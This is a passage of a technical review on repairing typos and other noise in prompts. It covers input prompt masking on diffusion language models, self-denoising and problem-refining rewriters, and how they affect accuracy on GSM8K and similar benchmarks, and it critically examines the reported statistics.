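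For long prompts, scoring takes most of the computation. A 1,000-token prompt needs 1,000 copies of 1,000 tokens each, so the model processes a million token positions before it repairs anything. Writing a 128-token answer to that prompt in 128 steps requires processing about 144,000 positions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, define a token's quality by the same probability that IPM uses, but they object to computing it directly because every token needs its own pass. Their method trains a small add-on that estimates all the scores in a single pass.

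### Results on LLaDA

The most detailed results are for LLaDA on 200 GSM8K problems with neighbouring-key typos at a rate of 15%, a rate not used in the main robustness comparison. The last column gives the average number of tokens the method changed in each prompt.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Difference from noisy baseline | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 62.5 | +13.0 | – |
| Noisy baseline | 49.5 | – | – |
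| TopK, K = 1 | 49.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 50.0 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| TopK, K = 3 | 50.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| TopK, K = 5 | 46.5 | −3.0 | 2.4 |
| TopK, K = 10 | 48.0 | −1.5 | 4.6 |
| Uniform, ρ = 0.10 | 44.0 | −5.5 | 3.2 |
| EditDistance | 47.5 | −2.0 | 8.2 |
| Hybrid | 42.5 | −7.0 | 9.0 |
| Threshold, τ = 0.10 | 39.5 | −10.0 | 17.5 |
| Threshold, τ = 0.20 | 32.5 | −17.0 | 19.7 |
| Threshold, τ = 0.30 | 32.5 | −17.0 | 20.9 |
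| Threshold, τ = 0.50 | 28.5 | −21.0 | 23.0 |
| Iterative | 30.0 | −19.5 | 24.0 |

Noise reduced LLaDA's correct answers by 26 out of 125. The best version of IPM recovered one of them, a recovery share of 4%, by changing only one or two tokens per prompt. Iterative and the three higher Threshold settings did more damage than the typos. With τ = 0.50, LLaDA lost a further 42 correct answers.

For three of the variants, Yadav and colleagues also give results with swapped letters (transpositions) and on TriviaQA:

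| Method | GSM8K, neighbouring keys | GSM8K, transpositions | TriviaQA, neighbouring keys | TriviaQA, transpositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy baseline | 49.5 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| TopK (best K) | 50.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| EditDistance | 47.5 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Hybrid | 42.5 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Three of these twelve results are above the baseline. On TriviaQA with transpositions, EditDistance gained 1.5 points and Hybrid gained 1 point, or three and two questions out of 200. Yadav and colleagues' claim in their main text that no variant improves on the noisy baseline is therefore not literally true. Their wording in the appendix, that no variant *reliably* improves on it, is more accurate.

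The evidence for a second model, Dream, is very weak because Yadav and colleagues tested IPM on it with only 20 questions per condition. Their example of harm from Threshold is a drop in accuracy from 15% to 0% on TriviaQA with transpositions, or from three correct answers to none. Three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. According to the appendix, the table of four conditions above includes Dream results, but figures such as 49.5% are impossible with 20 questions, since accuracy must be a multiple of 5%. The first column also matches LLaDA's results exactly, so the whole table almost certainly shows LLaDA.

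### What 200 questions can rule out

Yadav and colleagues don't report how many answers each variant repaired and how many it broke, which McNemar's test needs. The totals still set limits. With τ = 0.20, LLaDA had 65 right answers instead of 99. The least favourable case for finding a difference would be that all 65 were on questions it had previously got wrong. Even then, McNemar's statistic would be

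$$\frac{(65-99)^2}{65+99} = 7.0,$$

well above the 3.84 needed for significance. The same argument covers the higher thresholds and Iterative, so the harm from heavy masking is real for this set of questions and typos.

For τ = 0.10, a loss of 20 answers is significant unless more than 104 of the 200 outcomes changed. About 100 would change if the answers before and after masking were unrelated, so this loss is very probably real too. Hybrid lost 14 answers, which is significant only if no more than 50 outcomes changed, so that loss may or may not be real.

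The data are much less informative about small gains. If TopK with K = 2 changed the outcome on about 20 questions, the 95% interval for its effect would run from about −4 to +5 points. With 40 changed outcomes, the upper end would be nearly 7 points, half the drop caused by the typos. The score fell two points with EditDistance, but if 40 outcomes changed, a true gain of four points would still be compatible with that result. Light masking might therefore help a little, but this experiment couldn't show it.

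The IPM test used 200 questions and could have been larger. GSM8K's test set has 1,319, and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes runs of Dream on all of them. If a fix changed one outcome in ten, using the full set would narrow the margin of error to less than two points. Repeating the test with different random typos would also help. Every accuracy in the IPM results corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 200, which suggests a single draw of typos, whereas the main robustness comparison averages three draws.

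### Overconfident answers

To explain why the model couldn't find the typos, Yadav and colleagues draw on another of their findings, that diffusion models are overconfident. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure this, they sort the answers into 15 bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap,

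$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{15} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. The table shows mean confidence on clean prompts, with the ECE in brackets.

| Task | LLaDA | LLaMA-3 | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.999 (0.814) | 0.837 (0.292) | 0.990 (0.740) | 0.852 (0.535) |
| GSM8K | 0.976 (0.351) | 0.821 (0.362) | 0.983 (0.183) | 0.911 (0.131) |
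| ARC-Challenge | 1.000 (0.140) | 0.768 (0.077) | 0.994 (0.144) | 0.873 (0.118) |

LLaDA answered fewer than one in five trivia questions correctly, yet its average confidence was 99.9%. At a noise rate of 30%, the diffusion models' confidence was still 93% or above even though their accuracy had collapsed, whereas the autoregressive models became less confident as they got worse. The raw confidence score would therefore give little warning to a service that asks users for clarification when the model is unsure.

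Part of the contrast comes from how Yadav and colleagues measured it. For a diffusion model, they feed the finished answer back in and average the highest probability at each position, so the model can already see the whole answer. For an autoregressive model, they use the probability of each token when the model generated it. As a check, they also used LLaDA's probabilities from the step at which each token was fixed. LLaDA's average ECE over the three tasks fell from 0.433 to 0.385, still about twice LLaMA-3's 0.187. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), which uses LLaDA's probabilities to assign labels to texts, provides some outside support, reporting typical errors of 0.4 to 0.7 before any adjustment.

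LLaDA's confidence scores are far too high, but their order still helps somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time. In principle, a masking rule could use only the order of the scores, as TopK does.

The Dream figures in this table also cast doubt on the earlier robustness comparison, in which the model solved only 19.0% of the clean problems. On GSM8K, Dream had a mean confidence of 0.983 and an ECE of 0.183. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so at least 80% of Dream's answers must have been right. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) report 81.0% for Dream in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, so the higher figure is more believable.

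A faulty sampler is a likely cause of Dream's 19%. Yadav and colleagues warn that Dream does three to four times worse on long answers with the default sampling method in a popular software library, and they mention a "corrected sampler" for the later IPM run. They state that they used the recommended settings everywhere, but 19% is about what the default would produce. If so, Dream's apparent weakness under noise on GSM8K comes from a bad configuration. LLaDA's 62.5% is also lower than the 70.8% that Fujinuma and Sakaguchi measured, but the prompt format or the choice of questions could explain a difference that small.

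### Did the detector flag too little or too much?

According to Yadav and colleagues, the variants that rely on the model's own scores fail because the model gives corrupted tokens "near-1.0 log-probabilities" (they must mean probabilities, since a log-probability is never above zero). They reason that the model scores each token within an otherwise clean context, so even "teh" gets a high probability.

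If that were true of IPM's detector, Threshold would flag almost nothing. But with τ = 0.10 it changed 17.5 tokens per prompt, and it can only change tokens it has flagged. So a typical prompt had at least 17 tokens to which the model gave a probability below 10%.

The near-1.0 figure fits a different measurement, a single pass over the full text with nothing masked. In that pass, the model receives as input each token whose probability it computes, so it can more or less copy it. Yadav and colleagues also measured confidence in finished answers this way. IPM's pseudocode masks each token before scoring it, so the model can't copy it. Either the code they ran differs from the pseudocode, or their explanation applies to the single-pass measurement and not to IPM.

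Even when every token is visible, a model does not necessarily give each one a probability near 1.0. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced some of a pretrained model's visible tokens with wrong ones. Over 2,000 samples, the model gave the wrong tokens clearly lower probabilities on average than the correct ones.

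Lower average confidence in wrong tokens doesn't show where the error is in a particular text. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, put a single wrong token into short computer programs and measured the model's confidence in each visible token. LLaDA without instruction tuning was on average 0.235 less confident in wrong tokens than in correct ones, but the wrong token had the lowest confidence in only 18% of cases. It was among the five lowest in 77%. A rule that masked only the lowest-confidence token would usually mask a correct one, and a rule that masked the lowest five would usually mask the error along with four correct tokens. For Dream, the average gap was 0.578, yet the error had the lowest confidence in only 9% of cases.

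When the researchers let these models mask and rewrite the tokens they had low confidence in, extra rounds helped LLaDA but not Dream. For programs that started with a single error, the share that worked after Dream's edits fell from 77.6% after one round to 73.2% after four, because Dream often overwrote correct code and left the error in place. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) attributes the unreliability of such confidence scores to the training objective, which ignores visible tokens.

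IPM masks each token before scoring it, which avoids that weakness, but a low probability can mean either that the token is wrong or that many other tokens would fit. Kim and colleagues give the example of "I … to school", with one word still masked. "School" is valid, but its score may be low because one can go to many places. In "I eat a apple strudel", by contrast, the score correctly identifies "a" as the error, because almost nothing but "an" or "the" fits there.

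Masking a valid but unpredictable word can damage a prompt, because the unpredictable words are often the ones that matter. Kim and colleagues argue that such masking does no harm, since any likely replacement is about as good, but this is reasonable for text the model writes itself, not for prompts. In one GSM8K problem, Jay invited 22 people to a party and Gloria invited 36, and the problem also involves the price of small flags. "Balloons" would be as plausible as "flags" in most of the sentences, but if the model replaces only some of the mentions, the problem no longer makes sense. The minimum length of three characters protects "22" and "36", but it wouldn't protect "250" if the tokenizer keeps it as one token.

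Threshold seems to have made many such mistakes, judging by the number of tokens it changed. The two variants that rely on spelling changed 8 or 9 tokens per prompt, about half as many as the mildest Threshold setting. Most neighbouring-key typos produce strings that aren't words, so the spelling methods should catch many of them. Presumably, then, many of Threshold's changes were to correct words. The comparison is rough because Threshold can count several pieces of one misspelt word. Yadav and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged tokens were actually corrupted, which would settle the question.

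A detector that flags too many correct tokens can still miss typos. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that masking one token at a time biases the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. BERT, an earlier masked model, represents "souvenir" as "so", "uven" and "ir". When only one piece is hidden, the other two make it easy to predict, so each piece gets a high score even when the word is surprising. They recommend also hiding the word's later pieces when scoring each piece. Typos usually cause the tokenizer to split words, and the pieces of a familiar misspelling could raise each other's scores in the same way, causing the detector to miss it. But Kauf and Ivanova studied correct words, and nobody has measured how large the effect is for typos in LLaDA.

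TopK also changed fewer tokens than expected. With K = 1, the method masks the lowest-scoring token, and the model fills in its best guess using the same context it used to score that token. The token should stay the same only if it was already the best guess. That should be rare, because a typical prompt had at least 17 tokens with a probability below 10%, so TopK should have changed nearly one token per prompt. It changed 0.5, and about half of K at every other setting. Perhaps the code picks the K lowest scores first and then drops tokens with fewer than three characters, which are common among the pieces of misspelt words. The variant with the best accuracy therefore left many prompts unchanged.

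The scores may still have done better than chance. Uniform, which ignores them, lost 5.5 points with 3.2 changes per prompt, while TopK with K = 10 lost 1.5 points with 4.6 changes. The two differ by only eight questions, so this is weak evidence.

### Why a spell-checker didn't solve the problem

Hybrid replaces the model's scores with a spell-checker. It flags tokens that are missing from a dictionary, with a limit of two edits, presumably the distance to the nearest dictionary word. An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one letter, so "capiral" is one edit from "capital" and within the limit. The spell-checker ignores context, so it avoids the problem with "school" and "France", provided the dictionary contains them.

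Many correct strings aren't in a dictionary. If the dictionary leaves out first names, "Gloria" looks like a misspelling of "glory", which is two edits away. In a formula, "cos" is one edit from "cost". Yadav and colleagues attribute Hybrid's losses to false flags like these, especially on names and mathematical variables. Once Hybrid has masked "Gloria", the model has to make up a replacement from the context. If it changes one mention to "Maria" and leaves another, the problem seems to describe a third party host, and it may no longer be clear whose guests to add up. In a trivia question, masking a name often removes the only clue to the answer.

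This account is plausible, but Yadav and colleagues don't count the false flags, and their results don't fully fit it. Trivia questions are full of names, yet Hybrid did slightly better than the baseline on TriviaQA with transpositions. They also don't report how IPM affects clean prompts, where Hybrid should also lower accuracy if false flags cause the harm.

The EditDistance results suggest that masking itself may be a second cause. EditDistance changed almost as many tokens as Hybrid (8.2 against 9.0) but lost only two points, while Hybrid lost seven. If EditDistance does substitute the nearest dictionary word, the two methods found similar numbers of suspect tokens but repaired them differently. EditDistance would then use the letters that survive a typo, which Hybrid discards. The gap of ten questions could be chance, but its direction is consistent with masking being part of the problem.

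### Can these models refill a prompt at all?

Refilling can't change the number of tokens in the prompt, because each mask stands for exactly one token. If IPM flags both "cap" and "iral", the model has two slots to fill where the correct text needs one. It can write "capital" in two pieces, or add a word and produce "capital city", which is harmless here. IPM also can't restore a word that the user left out, because there is no slot for it.

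Training may be a greater obstacle. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi point out that the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream were trained to fill in answers to complete prompts, not the prompts themselves. To test whether this matters, they placed 128 masks before GSM8K questions, supplied 16 solved examples, and let the public models fill the masks. Dream solved 79.3% of the problems with the examples alone and 54.3% with the text it had filled in. LLaDA fell from 73.1% to 69.8% according to the paper's table, or to 64.8% according to its text. In the paper's printed example, LLaDA filled the masks with only end-of-text markers.

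They then fine-tuned LLaDA on a grading task, once with masks only in the answers and once with masks in the prompts as well. They measured how closely the model's grades matched human ones when it had filled in part of its own grading instructions. The correlation was 0.08 for the public model, 0.41 after fine-tuning with masks only in the answers, and 0.55 after fine-tuning with masks in the prompts too. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on the task, and masking the prompts added the rest.

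A block of 128 masks is much harder to fill than one gap in the middle of a sentence. LLaDA's original training also included many isolated gaps, and some of its ability to fill them should survive instruction tuning. So these results don't show that LLaDA refills prompts badly in IPM. But they suggest that poor refilling could explain IPM's failure, which Yadav and colleagues attribute instead to how a model handles noise while it writes the answer.

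An easy way to test this explanation would be to change the model that does the refilling. The replacement could be iLLaDA, for which Nie and colleagues kept masking prompts during fine-tuning, or LLaDA before its instruction tuning. It would repair the prompt, and the same LLaDA as before would answer it. If accuracy rose above the noisy baseline, that would show the refilling was at fault.

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no such test, no replication of the IPM results and no published reply to them. Yadav and colleagues say they are releasing their code, but there seems to be no public repository yet. Until there is one, other researchers can't check whether the detector masked each token before scoring it, or how many of the 17.5 tokens it changed were typos.

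## When does rewriting the whole prompt help?

Input prompt masking hides the letters of a suspect word before repairing it, whereas a rewriter can use those letters. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison, testing a rewriter and a method related to masking on the same noisy text. The rewriter recovered a good part of the lost accuracy, while the related method lowered accuracy further.

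### Masking and rewriting on the same instructions

Agrawal and colleagues damaged only the instructions, not the texts to be classified. An instruction such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" precedes every film review in a test set, so one bad edit can spoil all the answers. They used six instructions for each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a review is positive. The models were Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, an older and smaller model from Google.

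The noise was harsher than ordinary typing errors because a search program tried many edits and kept those that lowered accuracy most. It couldn't change the answer labels or common function words. One version of the attack changed characters ("Evaluane", "clahsify"), and the other replaced words with supposed synonyms that sometimes made no sense in context. In one of the paper's examples, "the given pair of sentences" became "the made coupling of condemns", because "sentences" can also mean "condemns".

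In *self-denoising*, the model is given the damaged instruction, three worked examples of repairs and a list of words it mustn't change. It then writes a corrected version. The iterative form feeds the correction back into the model until nothing changes, for at most five rounds. The fine-tuned form first trains a small set of extra weights on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean texts.

The relative of masking is *perplexity smoothing*. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

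$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})\right).$$

Smoothing ranks the instruction's words by how much deleting each one changes the perplexity. It masks the top word, has a masked language model suggest five replacements, and keeps the versions of the instruction with the lowest perplexity. Then it does the same for the next word, up to ten words in all. Like input prompt masking, it uses a language model's probabilities to look for suspicious words and discards their letters.

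To score the methods, Agrawal and colleagues use the performance drop rate,

$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{noisy, fixed}}}{A_{\text{clean, fixed}}}.$$

This measure is the same as the relative degradation (RDI) when no fix is used. If a fix is used, both accuracies are measured with it applied. The last column of the table shows how much each method reduced the average drop.

| Method | PDR, changed characters | PDR, substituted words | Average improvement |
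|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.077 | 0.174 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.110 | 0.182 | −16.3% |
| Ensembling | 0.037 | 0.130 | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 0.053 | 0.113 | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 0.016 | 0.130 | 41.7% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 0.015 | 0.125 | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned, iterative | 0.030 | 0.072 | 59.2% |

Ensembling samples five rewrites of the instruction, has the model answer with each, and takes the majority label. It did worse than a single rewrite, possibly because sampling adds randomness. Representation alignment trains the model to produce more similar internal vectors for damaged and clean instructions, without changing the instruction itself.

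The models' accuracy averaged about 80% on clean instructions and 70% on damaged ones. Iterative self-denoising raised the latter to about 74%, and the fine-tuned version raised it to about 75%. The two methods differ less than the figures of 44.3% and 59.2% suggest, because fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean instructions by a point, which makes the PDR look better.

Plain self-denoising removed about four fifths of the performance drop from changed characters but only a quarter of the drop from substituted words. "Clahsify" still has most of the letters of "classify", but "condemns" is a correctly spelt word that gives little hint that the original word was "sentences". Fine-tuning helped with substituted words, but its training pairs included examples of the same attack on other texts, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that attack. Fine-tuning did worse than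 plain self-denoising on changed characters, which are closer to what people type.

Smoothing's failure is consistent with the results for input prompt masking, but it isn't a clean test of masking against rewriting because the two methods used different models. Smoothing used DistilRoBERTa to fill the gaps and GPT-2 to score the results, and both are far weaker than the Llama 3 model that did its own rewriting. Smoothing could also replace up to ten words, enough to replace all five content words it was allowed to change in the sentiment instruction above. On clean instructions, smoothing lowered performance by less than a point, perhaps because the neighbouring words and the answer labels kept the task clear. In a misspelt instruction, the neighbouring words may be misspelt too. Having Llama 3 fill the same gaps would show how much of the failure comes from masking itself.

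These instructions are also easier to rewrite than most prompts. They follow the same formula as the three worked examples, and the protected labels reveal much of the task. A model can predict the rest of the sentence from "'positive' or 'negative'", but it can't predict a detail such as the 22 guests in a maths problem.

### Rewriting a maths problem before solving it

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, tested rewriting on problems where the details matter. They turned 220 grade-school maths problems into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers. A program fills the slots, checks that the numbers still make sense, and calculates the right answer. It then adds up to four kinds of noise:

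| Level | Chance of each irrelevant sentence | Grammar error per sentence | Symbols inserted per character | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.4% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 0.8% | Yes |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 1.2% | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 1.6% | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% | Yes |

"Grammar errors" include typos such as "inhces". The inserted symbols never touch the numbers. The question always comes last, even when the program shuffles the other sentences.

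Irrelevant sentences are a different problem from damaged wording, and they may be less common in practice than the benchmark implies. Zhang and colleagues had the model QwQ-32B check 100 real user prompts of more than 300 words, and it flagged grammar errors in 28% and irrelevant information in only 10%.

Their remedy is an instruction to refine the problem before solving it. The model removes irrelevant details, corrects the language, puts the statements in order, and then works through its own version step by step. All of this happens in one response. If $x$ is the noisy problem, $T'$ the instruction, $q$ the refined problem and $z$ the reasoning, the model draws its answer $y$ from

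$$p(y \mid T', x, q, z).$$

The model therefore receives both the noisy problem $x$ and the rewrite. If the rewrite drops a number, the model can still get it from $x$.

In one problem from the paper, the model has to work out how many of a rink's 92 bumper cars are green. An irrelevant sentence mentions that 11 grey cars will arrive next week. Without refining the problem, Qwen2.5-3B added the grey cars to the total and answered 2. A version trained with supervised examples left them out of its rewrite and correctly answered 14. A version trained by reinforcement learning copied them into its rewrite but ignored them in the calculation and also answered 14, so a correct answer evidently doesn't require a perfect rewrite.

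According to the abstract, this prompt gives "consistent performance gains" of 2 to 12%. The table below compares ordinary step-by-step prompting with refining for nine of the 14 models. The figures for noisy prompts are averages over the five noise levels, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Clean: ordinary → refined | Noisy: ordinary → refined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 → 26.4 | 18.9 → 22.7 |
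| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3 → 76.6 | 66.1 → 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.5 → 36.1 | 24.9 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 62.1 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.9 → 84.5 | 79.7 → 82.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.6 → 84.3 | 82.2 → 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 → 87.5 | 84.5 → 82.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.5 → 88.4 | 85.5 → 86.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 88.0 → 83.6 | 78.9 → 81.3 |

Refining noisy problems raised accuracy in 53 of the 70 combinations of model and noise level, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in three. GPT-4o never improved, and its best result was no change at Level 4. Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse at every level except Level 4, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often repeated only the final question instead of restating the problem.

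Refining could also hurt clean prompts. Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B each lost 4.3 points, or 19 of the 440 test problems. When the prompt included a worked example, both models did slightly better with refining than without. GPT-4o still did worse on clean problems, but it now gained 2.5 points at Level 5. The wording of the rest of the prompt seems to matter about as much as the request to refine.

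The largest gains, 11.1 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 9.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, were at Level 4. With ordinary prompting, these two models did about ten points worse there than at Level 5, even though Level 5 is noisier. The same dip appeared in the runs with a worked example, so it probably isn't chance, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Llama 3.1 8B solved only 18.9% of the clean problems, although the same model reaches 82.8% on ordinary GSM8K in another study of noisy prompts. The templates can hardly explain the whole gap, and a problem with the answer format or the choice of model version seems more likely. Refining also helped the model more on clean problems than on noisy ones, so the gain didn't come mainly from removing noise.

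### Which noise did refining remove?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the kinds of noise one at a time. For Llama 3.1 70B at the highest rate of each, the results were:

| Noise | Ordinary | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Grammar errors | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| Shuffled sentences | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Inserted symbols | 66.2 | 68.3 |

Grammar errors, which include typos, lowered this model's score by only 1.4 points even with one in every sentence, so refining had almost no loss to recover. Irrelevant sentences and stray symbols lowered the score far more, and refining recovered about a fifth of each loss. These gains amount to seven and nine problems if the test set again had 440, so it's easy to read too much into them.

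The same experiment on Llama 3.2 3B has a more serious flaw. Seven of the ten accuracies reported for grammar errors match those for irrelevant sentences to the second decimal. Two kinds of noise wouldn't produce so many matches by chance, so some of the numbers are probably copies, and we can't use the smaller model's results to tell which kind of noise refining handles best.

In a preliminary test on five factual questions from each of 30 templates, rewriting lowered Claude 3.5's score by 3 to 10 points at every noise level, including on clean questions. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the clean questions by 22 points, far more than removing noise could explain.

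### Training a model to refine

Prompting relies on an ability the model already has. Zhang and colleagues also trained six smaller models to refine problems. In the supervised stage, QwQ-32B wrote refined problems and solutions, and the researchers trained the models only on those that reached the right answer. In the reinforcement stage, each model wrote its own refinements and received a reward for a correct final answer, with no separate reward for a good refinement.

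At Level 5, Llama 3.2 3B went from 12.5% to 34.8% after the supervised stage and 48.4% after both. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 56.1%, reached 65.2%. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on rewriting, as a comparison with models trained to solve the problems directly shows:

| Model and training | Without refining | With refining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 30.0 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reinforcement | 41.4 | 48.4 |
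| Qwen2.5 3B, supervised | 35.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, reinforcement | 40.2 | 45.0 |

For Llama 3.2 3B, training without refining accounts for 29 of the 36 points gained, and refining adds the other seven. The training results are still better evidence for rewriting than the prompting results, because refining adds five to seven points in both models and with both kinds of training.

The split between training and test problems may inflate the totals, though. Each template produced ten problems, and the paper gives only the proportions of the split. If the split was random, the models trained on the same templates and irrelevant sentences that appeared in the test, and could have learned which sentences to ignore. The rewriting version may have benefited more from this, since picking out irrelevant sentences is part of its task. On ordinary GSM8K, which has no added noise, refining improved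 the trained Llama model by only 1 to 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to entropy, which is high in a noisy problem and which refining lowers before the model starts to reason. As evidence, they report that the perplexity of the problems fell from 62 to 11 after Qwen2.5-3B's supervised training. But the version with reinforcement training solved more problems, even though its rewrites had a perplexity of 37. Smoothing, which selects edits that lower perplexity, is a stronger counterexample because it made answers worse. A rewrite can be predictable and still lose the user's request, and keeping that request matters more than lowering perplexity.

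### Noise between all the letters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) show this more directly in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, because they checked whether the rewrites were correct. Their noise, meant to prevent cheating in online exams, inserts one, two or three invisible Unicode characters after every visible one. A student sees a normal question, but if they copy it into a chatbot, the chatbot receives "the" as six or more tokens.

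Even one inserted character sharply reduced accuracy. Qwen3-30B, which can answer directly or generate long reasoning first, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% on GSM8K with reasoning and from 94.1% to 43.4% without it. With two inserted characters, its accuracy fell to 7.0% and 4.7%, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 93.6% to 10.0% with one inserted character. DeepSeek-Reasoner was far more robust, solving 70.6% of problems even with three.

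Accuracy depended on the variety of the noise as well as its amount. In one test, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when the inserted character was always the same and 2.2% when the program drew from all 256 characters of this type. Longer problems were also harder. With one inserted character and a long, irrelevant introduction, the model's accuracy without thinking fell from 43.4% to 5.2%.

Zhuo and colleagues then told the model that the text contained meaningless characters and told it to remove them before answering. In another version, they also showed it one example of a rewritten problem.

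| Qwen3-30B | Clean | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Thinking, told to remove noise | – | 72.8 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| No thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| No thinking, told to remove noise | – | 66.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| No thinking, with an example | – | 78.8 | 20.8 | 8.5 |

With one inserted character, the instruction recovered 40% of the loss in thinking mode and 45% in non-thinking mode, and adding the example raised the non-thinking figure to 70%. (The paper's text lists the 78.8% under thinking mode, but its tables list it under non-thinking mode.) With two or three inserted characters, the model stayed close to the floor because it couldn't read the problem it was supposed to restate.

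To find out why the instruction worked, Zhuo and colleagues had Qwen3-30B sort its own responses by whether they contained a correct rewrite, a faulty one or none. These are the results without thinking and with one inserted character:

| Prompt | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite | No rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22.4% of responses, 93% right | 44.9%, 28% right | 32.7%, 33% right |
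| Told to remove noise | 82.2%, 76% right | 17.2%, 28% right | 0.5%, 0% right |
| With an example | 87.5%, 85% right | 12.4%, 40% right | 0.1%, 0% right |

Zhuo and colleagues found that 50% of responses that attempted a rewrite were correct, compared with 33% of those that didn't. The whole advantage came from correct rewrites, since responses with a faulty rewrite did no better than those with none.

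Selection explains part of that advantage. A model is more likely to restate short, simple problems correctly, and those problems are also easier to solve. When the instruction made correct rewrites nearly four times as common, the share of them followed by a right answer fell from 93% to 76%, as one would expect if the group now included harder problems. But selection can't explain why total accuracy rose by 23 points on the same problems. About 12% of all the problems went from a wrong answer with no rewrite to a right answer with a correct rewrite.

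The example had an even larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, raising its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. Without the example, the model rewrote only 5% of the problems. With it, the model rewrote all of them, about half correctly. It solved 80% of the problems it rewrote correctly and 22% of the rest. So the model had an ability to read noisy text that it rarely used without the example.

Simple code suits this particular noise better than a language model does, because the inserted characters belong to a known set. A few lines could delete them all before the question reaches the model. A rewriter is more useful for noise that no simple rule can undo.

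### Correcting first and answering separately

In the maths studies discussed so far, the model rewrites the question and answers it in a single response. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps. GPT-4o first damages some questions in a chosen way, then uses pairs of damaged and clean questions to write an instruction for undoing that damage. A model follows this instruction to correct each new question. The answering model then receives the corrected question without the damaged version, and a second automatically written instruction guides its answer.

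On six sets of maths problems, GPT-3.5 averaged 84.3% on clean questions. Scrambled or wrong letters lowered its accuracy to 77.5%, and the full method raised it to 82.2%. Homophones ("bee" for "be") lowered it to 72.2%, and the full method raised it to 81.7%. Correction accounted for most of the improvement. On GSM8K, the correction step alone came within about a percentage point of the full method for both kinds of noise.

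The method uses a separate correction instruction for each kind of noise, which effectively gives the corrector advance information about what is wrong with the question. A real service would not have this information. The instruction for irrelevant information, for example, is to remove extraneous details. Mu and colleagues suggest GPT-4o as a possible corrector but don't clearly state which model corrected the test questions. If it was GPT-4o, a stronger model was correcting prompts for a weaker one.

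Stronger answering models had less to gain. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, scrambled letters lowered the scores of GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini by an average of 1.3 points, and the method recovered that loss. With homophones and reordered words, scores with the method were about 1.5 points above the clean baseline, so part of the gain must come from the guidance rather than from removing noise. The paper doesn't report results for the full method on clean questions, which would show how large that part is.

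Putting a separate corrector in front of a model is an older idea. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed word recognition as a defence against misspellings in 2019, and the search-query corrector from 2021 worked on the same principle. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) lists grammar checkers, programs that standardise terminology, and rewriting by language models among today's tools for repairing prompts.

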